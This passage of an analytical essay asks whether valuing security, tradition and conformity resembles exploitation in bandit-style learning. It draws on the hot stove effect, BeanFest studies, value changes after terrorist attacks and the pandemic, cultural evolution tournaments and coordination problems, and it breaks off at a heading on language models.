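Denrell and March named the hot stove effect after this idea in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They note that observers usually attribute people's caution and resistance to change to traits such as risk aversion or unwillingness to change, and they explore an explanation that needs no such trait. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes the mechanism for learning algorithms. A learner that pursues options it thinks are good and avoids those it thinks are bad will correct its overestimates as it keeps trying the overrated options, but it won't correct its underestimates because it has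 stopped trying the underrated ones.

Suppose an unfamiliar option pays either +2 or −1 with equal chances, an average of 0.5 a play, while doing nothing pays 0. A learner tries the option and continues for as long as its average result isn't below zero. Half of all such learners get −1 the first time and never come back. Others quit after later losses, so in the long run about 62 in 100 abandon an option that would have paid them well. If we reverse the payouts to −2 and +1, the option is worth −0.5 a play, and every learner eventually gives it up. So of the two possible mistakes, only avoiding a good option can last forever.

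These learners are strictly exploiters, but one that fails once and never tries again looks timid to an onlooker. This gives the comparison between conservation and exploitation some support, because it shows how a person could come to look security-minded without any special concern for security. Denrell also extends the theory to learners who choose a disappointing option less often instead of avoiding it completely. A man who had one bad holiday abroad may still go every ten years, so he will take a long time to find out that he was unlucky the first time.

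We can distinguish this kind of avoidance from a concern for safety by showing the person an option's results without requiring them to choose it. A learner who avoids an option only because of one unlucky result should return to it when he sees the results others have been getting from it. The woman with the savings already knows what restaurants pay, so seeing more figures won't change her mind.

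### Beans and stocks

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) used a game built around this mechanism, called BeanFest, to study how people form attitudes. Players see cartoon beans that differ in shape and number of speckles, and decide whether to accept each one. Accepting a good bean gains points and accepting a bad one loses them. Rejecting a bean leaves the score unchanged, so the player learns nothing about its value. Players ended up knowing the bad beans better than the good ones, as the hot stove effect predicts. When players were also shown how many points each rejected bean would have gained or lost them, the difference shrank until it was no longer statistically detectable.

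*Political ideology, exploration of novel stimuli, and attitude formation* (Shook and Fazio, 2009) used the game to compare political conservatives with liberals. The 58 players, all American psychology students, saw 36 beans three times each. Each bean was worth plus or minus 10 points. Players started with 50 points, won a dollar for reaching 100 and lost 50 cents for falling to zero. Afterwards they said which beans they thought were good and filled in a questionnaire about their politics.

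More conservative students accepted fewer beans, with a correlation of −0.30. They didn't learn less overall, but they were better at recognising bad beans than good ones, and this gap correlated with conservatism at 0.28. Once Shook and Fazio took account of how many beans each student had accepted, the second correlation fell to 0.13 and was no longer significant. In their interpretation, cautious players reject good beans they wrongly believe to be bad, never discover the mistake, and conclude that the bean world is harsher than it is.

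Conservative students may have accepted fewer beans out of something more like pessimism than exploitation. The correlation between conservatism and accepting beans was −0.27 in the first third of the game, when every bean was new, and it stayed about the same afterwards. If conservative students had simply been exploiters put off by early losses, the difference should have started near zero and grown. A difference from the start looks more like a pessimist's reluctance to accept anything unknown. However, an exploiter who initially assumed that most beans were bad would behave the same way, and similar-looking beans let players learn something even in the first round. With only 58 students, the true correlation could also lie anywhere between about −0.52 and −0.05.

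A larger German study replicated the result in one game and reversed it in another. Fiagbenu (2022), in *On the nature of ideological beliefs systems*, reports an experiment with Jutta Proch and Thomas Kessler in which 115 students played BeanFest and 110 played StockFest, a game with the same pictures and payouts. BeanFest players ate beans to stay alive, while StockFest players bought "stocks" to become rich and avoid bankruptcy. Conservatism correlated with accepting fewer beans (−0.24) but more stocks (0.26). The learning pattern also reversed in StockFest, where liberals remembered the bad options better than the good ones.

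Fiagbenu concludes that conservatives and liberals are both cautious, but that conservatives are more careful about physical dangers and liberals about financial ones. If so, conservation values can't consist in a general reluctance to explore. A person could value security highly when it comes to his health and still take risks with his pension.

In *Of Unbiased Beans and Slanted Stocks*, Ruisch, Shook and Fazio reply that the original game mentioned only points, not eating, illness or death, so fear of poisoning can't explain why conservative students accepted fewer beans. They argue that StockFest gave a different result because conservatives already like stocks. In a survey of 335 people, conservatism correlated at 0.39 with a favourable view of the stock market and at 0.24 with a favourable view of stocks. Its correlation with a favourable view of beans was 0.09, which was not significant.

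Their reply matters for the comparison with exploitation, though they don't discuss it. A player who accepts stocks because she expects them to be good is acting like an exploiter who starts with a high estimate of their reward, so exploitation can explain StockFest. It explains BeanFest less easily, because conservatives had no lower opinion of beans than liberals did, though opinions of real beans may be a poor guide to what people expect from cartoon ones. On this reading, estimated rewards and caution both affect people's choices, and strong expectations can hide the effect of caution.

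The effect under debate may be very small. Johnston and Madson (2022), in *Negativity bias, personality and political ideology*, tested whether people on the right give more weight to bad things than to good ones. They used five behavioural measures, including BeanFest, in four national samples totalling about 4,000 Americans, and found no consistent link with ideology. A sample this size should easily reveal a correlation of −0.30, so the student result probably overstates any difference in the general population.

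*Being of one mind* (2024) describes the evidence that conservatives are more sensitive to negative things as fairly consistent in self-reports but inconsistent in measures of bodily reactions. Schwartz's values are also measured by self-report. Someone may sincerely say that safety matters a great deal to him and still accept as many beans as anyone else, perhaps because he doesn't see losing 50 cents as a threat to his safety.

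These studies also measured political ideology rather than conservation values. For instance, Shook and Fazio's questionnaire included a statement about abortion, which has little to do with whether a person wants a safe neighbourhood. A study that compared BeanFest scores with Schwartz's security items would be much more informative.

If avoidance does preserve mistaken fears, it may be because people lack evidence against those fears, rather than because they refuse to accept it. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) describes two studies that researchers with opposing views designed together. The researchers gave 6,181 Americans evidence on various questions and measured how much the participants changed their beliefs. Conservatives changed theirs less than liberals did, but the association was weak, at about 0.05, so conservatives respond to the evidence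 they receive almost as much as anyone else.

### Values after an attack or an epidemic

The ruin game predicts that greater danger will make people choose more cautiously. Psychologists have studied whether danger changes how much importance people give to security, which is a slightly different question.

Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova (2006), in *Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident*, happened to be collecting answers to Schwartz's questionnaire in Finland around September 11, 2001. In their first study, of 419 school pupils, those who answered the day after the attacks rated security as more important than a matched group had before the attacks. Stimulation was lower after the attacks. In two later groups, security had moved back towards its earlier level. Their second study, of 222 university students, found the same rise in security and the same partial return. Both studies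 compared different groups of people, so some of the difference could reflect who was in each group, but the similar pattern in both makes this less likely.

The change was fast, even though hardly anything about a Finnish teenager's own options was different on September 12. She had the same schools, buses and friends, and they served her about as well as before. If valuing security meant being attached to whatever had rewarded her most, the attacks would have given her no reason to become more attached to it.

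Americans' priorities changed in a similar way. *Americans' Value Preferences Pre- and Post-9/11* compares how people ranked four political values in 1994, 2002 and 2005. After the attacks, Americans were more willing to give up equality and economic security for social order, and by 2005 their preferences had returned to earlier levels. People seem to have given more weight to the kind of safety that was under threat, even at the expense of another kind, whereas a general retreat to safety should have raised both social order and economic security.

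Attacks can affect moral views too. *Boosting Belligerence* (Van de Vyver et al., 2016) compared two nationally representative samples, 2,031 people in total, surveyed about six weeks before the London bombings of July 2005 and one month after them. After the bombings, people placed more importance on loyalty to their own group and less on fairness. Loyalty isn't one of Schwartz's security values, but the change fits his view that security includes group stability as well as individual safety. The change is harder to describe as a preference for a familiar option, because group loyalty was just as familiar before the bombings.

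Evidence from the pandemic is better in one respect, because researchers followed the same people. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) uses annual surveys of Australians that began in 2017 and showed that values were stable before the pandemic. The researchers surveyed 2,321 people in April 2020 and 1,442 in November and December. Conservation values became more important during the pandemic. Openness to change became less important at first, but this had reversed by late 2020. The changes were greater among people who worried about the pandemic.

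The reversal is hard to reconcile with a single balance between exploring and exploiting. On any one play, a gambler who explores less must exploit more, and vice versa. Daniel and colleagues report a recovery for openness but none for conservation. In late 2020, Australians could apparently care about independence as much as they used to while still caring more than before about order and safety. The two ends of Schwartz's axis generally oppose each other, but they can change separately.

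If people's values follow the danger they perceive, those values should return to normal as the fear fades, which can take months. Bove, Efthyvoulou and Pickard (2023), in *Are the effects of terrorism short-lived?*, used a continuous survey of the British public to follow reactions to terrorist attacks. After large attacks, people's emotions and sense of risk remained heightened for up to 120 days, while the effects of smaller attacks disappeared within about a month. These periods are compatible with the partial return in Finland and the complete one in America. The pandemic was still going on when the Australians last answered, so we'd expect the change there to persist.

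### Danger is not drift

A learner in a bandit task should explore more when payouts drift. The Finns, Americans and Australians lived through far greater upheavals, yet their values moved towards security. This seems at first to contradict the idea that conservation and openness are positions on a scale from exploiting to exploring.

But drift makes old information less reliable without changing the risk of trying something, whereas danger raises that risk. In the ruin game, if the risky option's chance of ruin rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a player who must commit to one option should choose the risky one only in games of up to six rounds, rather than up to 25. She is still only trying to get the highest total. An epidemic similarly makes parties and air travel riskier, so a reward maximiser would also have stayed at home in April 2020.

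The reply works as a defence of reward maximisation, but it gives less support to the idea that valuing security resembles exploitation. It attributes the caution to the chance of ruin, which was not part of the original comparison between sticking with the best-known option and trying others. It also doesn't explain why people would rate security as a more important guiding principle in their lives, only why they would act differently.

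A fairer test would involve people whose industry is changing quickly but who have savings and a guaranteed income. Their old skills would become less useful, but failed experiments would do them little harm. If their openness values rose, that would suggest that people respond to drift much as a bandit learner should. If they still turned to security, we'd have to conclude that change itself feels threatening to them, whether or not it can hurt them.

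The role of worry in the Australian study also raises the question of how anxiety affects a person's calculations. Anxious people may overestimate the chance of harm, like a player who believes the chance of ruin is 0.3 when it is 0.1. Or they may judge the odds correctly but mind the harm more. If the player loses 10 points on ruin as well as all her future rounds, the risky option is better only for games of up to 12 rounds, even though she knows the chance of ruin is 0.1. Anxious people may also penalise uncertainty itself, which is the pessimist's rule. All of these make people explore less, so we may not be able to tell from their choices alone which one is responsible.

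People's reports of their fears can help to separate seeking reward from avoiding threat. *Values and risk perceptions* compares Turkish and Israeli participants' views about terrorist attacks. In both countries, people who valued security more had stronger emotions about the risk, and people who valued self-direction more had weaker ones. People high in stimulation and hedonism thought attacks were less likely. These findings are only correlational, but they suggest that security may have more to do with how much people mind a danger than with how likely they think it is.

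Information affects these kinds of anxiety differently. Accurate statistics should reassure someone who overestimates the chance of an attack, and experience should reassure someone who dislikes not knowing. Neither gives much comfort to a man who already knows that an attack is very unlikely but can't bear the thought of it happening to his children.

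## Is keeping a tradition the reuse of a known reward?

A learner needs some estimate of the reward from each option in order to exploit. People who keep a tradition often don't have one. A woman who preserves fish the way her grandmother did may never have tried another way, and may not be able to say what half the steps achieve. She may also feel bound by the custom even after hearing of a better method, whereas an exploiter switches as soon as another option looks better.

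Both points seem to count against treating tradition as exploitation. But people can know that something works without knowing why, and can learn what works from others. A group may also have tried the alternatives before any of its current members were born.

### Poisonous roots

Researchers who study cultural evolution, the process by which customs spread and change as people copy one another, argue that a custom can be very useful even if nobody who keeps it understands it. The best-known example is manioc, as described by Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints long extracts from his account. Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that is a staple food in much of the tropics, and its "bitter" varieties release cyanide when eaten.

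The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape the roots, grate them, and wash them to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

Boiling alone would remove manioc's bitter taste and prevent immediate symptoms such as vomiting, but enough cyanide would remain to cause goitre, leg paralysis and other illnesses after years of eating it. Henrich imagines a mother who decides that all this work is meant to remove the bitterness. She drops the steps that don't seem to help and has more time for her children. Her family seems well after each meal, so she has no reason to doubt her decision until they fall ill years later.

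The shortcut gives the same result for less work, as far as she can tell from the evidence available to her, so an exploiter would take it. If Henrich's account is right, keeping the tradition and exploiting lead to opposite choices here, and the tradition is safer because the person who keeps it doesn't act on her own estimate.

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the cooks need so much faith. The most laborious steps have obvious effects, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The last step is only waiting. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist who did most of the research on Tukanoan manioc, whether waiting changes the taste. She replied that it improves fermentation, which makes the bread taste more like sourdough and gives it a texture people prefer.

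A cook who waits because the bread tastes better is reusing a known reward, and her family gets protection from cyanide as a side effect. The Tukanoans also know of some alternatives. Wilson and Dufour (2002) note in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?* that the Tukanoans mainly grow high-cyanide cassava even though low-cyanide kinds are available.

Mercier and Morin accept that the preference for sourdough may come from growing up with bread made this way. They suggest testing this by giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures. Until someone does this, manioc is a weaker example of blind faith than its fame suggests, though it still shows how a custom could protect people from a danger they haven't noticed.

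### Knowing that it works

A gambler can exploit a slot machine without knowing how it works, as long as she knows what it has paid. Keeping a custom without understanding it can likewise be exploitation, if the person has some idea of its results.

*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) discusses an experiment that separates these two kinds of knowledge. French students, arranged in 14 chains of five, tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving four weights along its spokes. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two designs and their results to the next student in the chain.

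The average speed on the final try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, close to the highest possible speed of about 154. The students' understanding didn't improve. When the experimenters showed them ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster, the first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got about 4.5.

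In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. But students who inherited a theory about only one feature of the wheel mostly tried designs that fitted it, and learned less about the other feature. So an inherited explanation can narrow exploration without improving the results.

Rigoli and Lennon point out that the students may have wanted a fast wheel throughout and only learned which designs were fast. This is ordinary reward learning, and it was possible because each student received the speeds along with the designs. A man who inherits his family's funeral rites gets no such score for those rites or for other families' ceremonies. The objection to calling him an exploiter is that he hasn't compared the results, whether or not he could explain them.

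### Learning by copying

People could still acquire good customs without making the comparison themselves, by copying others who have made it. Rendell and his colleagues organised a computer tournament to find out when copying is beneficial (*Why Copy Others?*, 2010). They received 104 entries, each a program that controlled simulated agents.

The agents faced a bandit problem with 100 options. Most paid little, a few paid a lot, and the payoffs could change at any time. In each round, an agent chose one of three moves:

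- *Innovate* revealed the exact payoff of a random option the agent didn't yet know.
- *Observe* revealed, with some errors, an option that another agent was using and what it paid.
- *Exploit* meant using an option the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

Agents with higher average earnings had more offspring, which usually inherited their program.

The tournament thus treated copying as a way of learning, like trial and error, rather than as a kind of exploitation. An agent that observed gave up a round's reward to find out about an option. Successful agents then used that option only if it seemed better than the others they knew. By contrast, the imitator in the table of four options keeps choosing D whatever its reward. Knowing that someone learned a custom by copying her parents therefore doesn't explain why she keeps it.

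Copying was a surprisingly good way to learn. The winning program learned almost entirely by observing. When Rendell and his colleagues rewrote it to learn only by innovating and reran part of the final, it came last. Programs that relied on copying did well even when observing gave no useful information about payoffs, and even though the agent learned no new option from 53% of first-stage observations.

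Agents usually used the best option they knew, so anyone who copied them benefited from their choice. Suppose the value of each custom is set by rolling a die. Someone who picks a custom at random gets 3.5 on average. If every adult knows two customs and keeps the better one, someone who copies a random adult gets the higher of two rolls, which averages about 4.5, even if she doesn't know what any custom is worth.

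This advantage disappears if the people the child copies didn't choose between customs. When Rendell and his colleagues removed the effect of this selection from their simulations, copying did poorly. A child who copies her parents, who copied theirs, benefits from a choice that some ancestor made, but only if conditions haven't changed much since. Once the die is rolled again for every custom and the adults keep the customs they had, the child is back to an average of 3.5.

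A defender of the comparison can also argue that people copy because copying has brought them rewards. Researchers have described at least 26 rules that people use to learn from others, such as copying the majority or copying the successful. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that a single general reward-learning mechanism explains important parts of this collection. If so, a person who follows her elders may be exploiting the policy of following elders, regardless of what she knows about each custom. We would then expect her to follow them less once their customs start to serve her badly.

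Experiments on copying leave room for doubt about that prediction. In the studies that Henrich reviews, people copied irrelevant steps for getting a reward out of a box even when they were alone and the experimenters had explicitly told them not to. The tendency generally grew with age when the task was hard to understand. This could be a habit built up by a lifetime of rewards, or imitation that doesn't depend on rewards. Since an extra tap on a box takes almost no effort, the experiments can't show how quickly people would stop copying if it took a lot of effort.

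### Refusing a better offer

The man with the funeral rites may know the alternatives well and still feel he has no right to choose them. Suppose the old rites are worth 10 to him and a new ceremony is worth 7. If he is an exploiter, any inducement worth more than 3 should change his mind, and a cousin's offer to pay for the new ceremony should at least make him waver.

Psychologists use the terms "sacred values" and "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade for money or other goods. We could describe a refusal to trade away a tradition as exploitation by making the reward for keeping it so large that nothing outweighs it. But then even a slightly better chance of keeping the tradition would outweigh everything else. A grandfather would have to sell his house if that made his grandchildren 1% more likely to keep the tradition. Hardly anyone who refuses to sell a tradition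 goes that far to protect it.

The tradition more plausibly works as a rule that excludes some options before he compares the rest. He can then exploit among those that remain, for instance by choosing the cheapest undertaker who performs the old rites. Exploitation explains his choice among these undertakers, but not why he considered only them.

Some experimenters have reported that offering money for a protected value makes people refuse more firmly. The case against calling tradition-keeping exploitation shouldn't rest on this finding. It would need independent replication, and an exploiter could also refuse more firmly, because a generous offer can lower a person's estimate of the option she is being paid to take. If a stranger on a train offered you €500 to swap seats, you might suspect that something was wrong with his.

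Experimenters could test this explanation by setting the payment with a visible lottery. She could then infer nothing from the amount about the option or about anyone's motives for wanting her to take it. If larger payments still made her more determined to refuse, she would probably be objecting to the trade itself.

Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, proposes how reward learning could produce a binding value. On his theory, people compare general purposes by how well each would serve their basic needs across the situations they expect to meet. They choose the best one and pursue it in every situation, even where something else would serve them better. His example is Alexander the Great, who might devote his life to conquest, philosophy or luxury. The table gives Rigoli's hypothetical probabilities that acting on each purpose would be rewarding.

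| Place | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Palace | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Public square | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If Alexander divides his time equally between the three places, conquest gives him an average chance of 0.73, against 0.37 for either of the others. He therefore chooses conquest. Even in the palace, he tries to win the nobles' support for his next campaign, although drinking would be more rewarding there. An exploiter who picked the best conduct in each place would do better, averaging 0.80.

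This partly explains why people remain bound by a tradition even when they are offered something better. Someone who has adopted a rule for life doesn't reconsider it every time she has to give something up to follow it. Rigoli also allows that the model could give the immediate situation more influence. But his Alexander compares three purposes and picks one, whereas most people acquire a tradition before they are old enough to compare it with anything.

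People don't treat every tradition as binding. A reader of Mercier and Morin cites an outbreak of paralysis in 1981 that the doctor Hans Rosling traced to cassava. Everyone in the area knew that cassava needed three days of processing. But after a terrible harvest, the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, and poor farmers sold everything they had. They came home so hungry that they ate unprocessed roots from the fields. They had kept the custom because it made the roots safe to eat, and gave it up when they were too hungry to wait.

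### Can a group exploit for its members?

The best reply to both objections is that the learner is the group. Its ancestors explored, and its present members exploit what those ancestors found. On this view, it doesn't matter that a Tukanoan cook has never tried the shortcut, because people before her did and suffered for it. It also makes sense that the custom is binding, since this stops each generation from repeating old mistakes.

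Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this reply in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*. They ran a later tournament with 51 entries, in which agents could also spend a round improving an option they already knew. In one set of simulations, they tested about the closest a learning program can come to a lifelong traditionalist, a very simple program that observed once and then exploited the same option for the rest of its life.

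While most options were still crude, cleverer programs did better than the simple one. Once the population had made many improvements, the simple program did better, because almost anything it copied was good and further learning only reduced its earnings. In more than 80% of simulations, improved options eventually yielded more than the best unimproved option. If our customs have been refined this much, a person may do well to accept them without much thought.

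The result depends on some helpful assumptions. Improving an option always raised its payoff in the tournament, and the gain survived any later change in the environment. Real improvements can lose their value, as when a river shifts and leaves a village's canals dry. Miu and colleagues also found that making improvements generally wasn't worthwhile for the agent that made them, although everyone benefited. The simple program could do well only because other agents had experimented first.

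A group that was exploiting would change its customs when they stopped being rewarding. The successful programs in the 2010 tournament similarly learned more when their payoffs fell. Copying also worked well when payoffs changed often. When the winning program competed against the version that could learn only by innovating, the innovators could establish themselves only once payoffs had a 50% chance of changing each round. But copying worked because the agents being copied were themselves responding to the changes. The more faithfully people keep to inherited customs, the less a newcomer can learn from their behaviour about what works now.

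Rigoli and Lennon argue that when a society changes, people's own experiences of reward and punishment push them towards new values, while their habit of imitating the majority holds them to the old ones. Some taboos may therefore survive long after they have lost their use, especially if they aren't too demanding. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that this delay can help a group by keeping it from abandoning a workable way of life too hastily. But if a custom persists because everyone else keeps it, neither the group nor anyone in it is still exploiting a known reward.

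It is also unclear who has the information about rewards. The gambler remembers what her machines have paid, and each student in the wheel experiment could read the earlier speeds, but no Tukanoan had a record of how many people fell ill after using each recipe. Henrich suggests that people copied healthier and more successful people, so better recipes could spread without anyone working out which recipe was responsible. That is closer to natural selection, which doesn't require anyone to compare the options, than to choosing the option with the highest estimate.

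In Henrich's account, for example, Naskapi hunters in Labrador traditionally decided where to hunt caribou by heating a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and reading the cracks as a map. Caribou can learn to avoid places where they have met hunters, so returning to the last successful place may not work. The cracks were probably close to random, so the ritual may have kept the hunters unpredictable.

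If this is right, the tradition stopped each hunter from returning to the best spot he knew, as an exploiter would. We could still say that the group exploited the ritual, but it could do so only while the hunters misunderstood it. They believed the bones showed them where the caribou were, and nobody had estimated the benefits of hunting at random. Henrich suspects that if the hunters had realised the bones didn't foretell anything, they would have dropped the ritual or followed their own hunches.

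The group also doesn't necessarily get the best customs available. The programs that did best in Rendell's tournament tended to earn less when they had a population to themselves, because they relied on other programs' discoveries. More generally, according to the University of Notre Dame essay, cultural evolution may favour customs that help people survive and have children, and these needn't be the most truthful, moral or enjoyable ones. The "reward" in the group-level account therefore differs from anything a particular member is trying to get.

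The reply's main weakness as a defence of the comparison is that even if a group acts like an exploiter, its members may not. Sugar probably tastes good to us because our ancestors needed the energy, but a child who takes a second biscuit isn't thinking about energy. Similarly, a custom's history may explain why it exists without explaining why a particular person keeps it. Schwartz's questionnaires measure how much that person cares about tradition, so the comparison holds only if the person's own reasons resemble exploitation.

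### When a custom becomes the reward

To explain those reasons, Rigoli and Lennon distinguish what people believe their actions lead to from what people find rewarding for its own sake. Most models of learning concern the beliefs. Rigoli and Lennon use the term *cultural incentive learning* for how culture shapes what people find rewarding.

Rigoli and Lennon describe two ways this can happen. The first is *conditioned reinforcement*, in which something neutral becomes rewarding because it has often come before a reward. In one experiment, rats learned that a visual signal came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to get the signal alone, so they apparently wanted the signal itself. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that medieval French serfs whose lord punished disobedience could similarly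 come to value obedience for its own sake.

The other way is *imitative incentive learning*, in which people take over the goals they see others pursue. In an experiment with children aged three to five, giving them plastic discs for correct answers did not improve their performance at first. It did after they watched other children receive discs during a task. Rigoli and Lennon interpret this to mean that the children inferred that the others wanted discs, and came to want them too.

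In an ordinary bandit problem, a player can learn about a machine's payout by watching other gamblers, but watching them doesn't increase the payout. If Rigoli and Lennon are right, seeing that others care about a custom can make keeping it more rewarding to a person than it was before. She then doesn't need to compare it with other ways of getting the same reward, because part of the reward is keeping this particular custom. That would explain both why she doesn't make the comparison and why she refuses better offers.

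The evidence is suggestive at best. Wanting plastic discs for an afternoon is very different from lifelong devotion to a religion, and the children may have guessed that the discs would be useful later. Rigoli and Lennon acknowledge a similar uncertainty about people who copy the haircut of someone they admire. They may have come to like the haircut, or only hope that it will make others like them. It is still unclear how often people who copy a custom come to value it for its own sake.

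By the logic of the rat experiment, people who keep a custom only for its benefits should drop it when the benefits disappear. Spicy food may be an accidental test. Many spices kill bacteria. The biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman examined 4,578 traditional recipes and found that people in hotter climates used more spices, including more of those that kill bacteria most effectively. They proposed that spicing spread because it protected people from bad meat. If they are right, refrigerators removed much of the benefit, yet people with refrigerators still eat chillies. Henrich reports that children in the Mexican highlands learn to like the burning sensation gradually and without pressure, because they want to be like the people they admire.

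Those children come to enjoy chillies, so an adult who orders a hot curry is reusing a known reward, though not the one that may have started the custom. Religious fasting is different, because few people learn to enjoy hunger. A man who fasts for his health has a reason to stop if his doctor shows him that it does him no good, but that evidence doesn't affect his reason if he fasts because he values keeping the fast.

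## Is conformity a choice between options or coordination with other people?

The result of conforming often depends on what other people do and expect. A handshake, for example, works only if the other person also holds out a hand. A bandit problem leaves out this dependence, because a slot machine pays at the same rate whatever the other gamblers are playing. Someone who conforms may therefore face a different kind of problem from the gambler's, even if both of them stick with what they know.

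### Conventions and social norms

The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which people benefit from fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and like two restaurants equally, so each wants to go wherever the other will be.

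Lewis defines a convention as a regularity that everyone follows and expects everyone else to follow. If all but one person follow it, everyone wants that person to follow it too, and they would want the same for some alternative if people followed that instead. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have worked as well. A driver wants every other driver to keep to the right too, whereas a gambler has no reason to care which machine her neighbour plays.

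But people don't need any special respect for others' expectations to follow a convention like this. A man who enjoys annoying his neighbours still drives on the right because he doesn't want to crash. Schwartz's conformity value should matter more where following a rule means giving something up.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for rules of this kind. She explains in *The Grammar of Society* that they often go against narrow self-interest, and that we need them where people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. The encyclopedia describes two academics who swap houses for their sabbaticals. Suppose each gets 2 if both keep the houses clean, but one who leaves a mess while the other cleans gets 3. Each is tempted to leave a mess, but if both do, both are worse off than if they had cleaned.

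In Bicchieri's account, people follow a social norm only if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that others expect them to. She would brush her teeth whatever her colleagues did, but she wouldn't ask for a salary based on her education if they all went by seniority. A norm of tidiness therefore turns the house swap into something like the dinner problem. Each academic prefers to clean if the other does, and otherwise goes back to doing as he likes.

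### Switching alone

A numerical example shows the difference from a bandit problem. Suppose a village holds its market on Saturdays (convention A), but everyone would be better off if it were held on Wednesdays (convention B). If a share *p* of the traders come on Saturday and the rest on Wednesday, each Saturday trader earns 2*p* and each Wednesday trader earns 3(1 − *p*).

| Traders who have switched to Wednesday | Saturday pays | Wednesday pays | Average for all traders |
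|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

When everyone comes on Saturday, a trader who tries Wednesday alone sees his earnings fall from 2 to almost nothing. If *p* is the share of traders who come on Saturday, Wednesday pays more only when 3(1 − *p*) is greater than 2*p*, or when *p* is below 0.6, so more than 40% of the traders have to switch before anyone gains by joining them.

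In the earlier example with two slot machines, the gambler learned everything about the unknown machine from one play. The trader learns from his Wednesday only that Wednesday pays nothing when nobody else comes. He doesn't learn that it would pay 3 if everyone came, and a hundred more Wednesdays on his own wouldn't help. A long horizon doesn't make the experiment worthwhile unless his example persuades others to follow.

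A trader may also know all about the alternative already. Even if he has seen a thriving Wednesday market in the next village, he has good reason to turn up on Saturday in his own, because he has no assurance that the others will move with him. He could get that assurance from a meeting or an order from the council, but not from exploring.

The trader who stays with Saturday does what an exploiter would do, since Saturday has the higher average in his records. But it would be misleading to say he prefers exploitation to exploration, because exploring is a poor choice for any individual here, however curious. The village can still be stuck with the worse market day.

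### Being right and being accepted

People also go along with others when there is nothing to coordinate. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons for this. Under informational influence, a person treats what others say or do as evidence about the world, as when a tourist follows a crowd out of a station because they probably know the way. Under normative influence, a person tries to meet others' expectations, as when he laughs at his boss's joke without finding it funny.

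In their experiment, 101 students judged which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was easy to see, but on 12 of every 18 judgments, three other participants appeared to give the same wrong answer. In one version, the students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, and an accomplice controlled the lights that supposedly showed the others' answers.

Some of these students were also told that they belonged to a group, and that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. On average, they followed the wrong answer 12.47 times out of a possible 24, compared with 5.92 times for students outside a group. Since every error reduced the group's chance of winning, a student who cared only about the tickets should have reported what he saw. Seven of the 15 group members mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, while none of the students outside a group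 did.

The prize may also have made students think that the others were being careful, which would make the others' answers better evidence. But another result suggests that expectations mattered too. Students sitting face to face made an average of 7.08 errors of this kind, but only 2.52 when they first wrote down their own answers on a signed sheet that the experimenter would collect. The lines and the others' answers were the same, but the students now had a reason to stand by what they had written.

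A bandit learner can easily use informational influence, as the copying programs in Rendell's tournament did. Schwartz's conformity value is mainly about normative influence, since it concerns not upsetting people or breaking their rules. Someone high in conformity might therefore agree to a colleague's plan in a meeting while privately thinking another plan is better. Their estimate of which plan is best hasn't changed, so exploiting that estimate can't explain why they agreed.

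### Agents that punish one another

Some machine-learning experiments include other agents' reactions, so they resemble conformity more closely than a bandit does. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), simulated agents learned by trial and error to gather berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, so agents struggled to work out what had harmed them.

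Köster and colleagues report that the agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo, meaning other agents punished it. The punishment was a much clearer signal than the poison. If neighbours had scolded the mother in Henrich's manioc example on the day she skipped a step, she would have had a reason to go back to the old recipe, even if none of them knew about the cyanide.

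Köster and colleagues then added what they call a "silly rule", a taboo against a harmless berry. Agents gained nothing by obeying it except avoiding punishment, yet overall returns rose further. Their explanation is that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general. The benefit appeared in the middle stages of learning, so pointless rules may speed up learning but be of little use once agents have learned the important rules.

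An agent that tried the harmless berry alone, as a gambler tries machines, would find nothing wrong with it. Its only reason to avoid the berry is how the others react. Many human rules about food, clothing and manners seem similar, and someone high in conformity follows them without needing to think that the forbidden thing is bad in itself. But the simulation shows only that pointless rules can help a group, and human societies may have them for other reasons.

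These agents still learned from reward, which included punishment. The study is therefore evidence against treating conformity as a one-player bandit problem, but it is consistent with the idea that conformity is reward-seeking among other players.

### Language models that agree on a name

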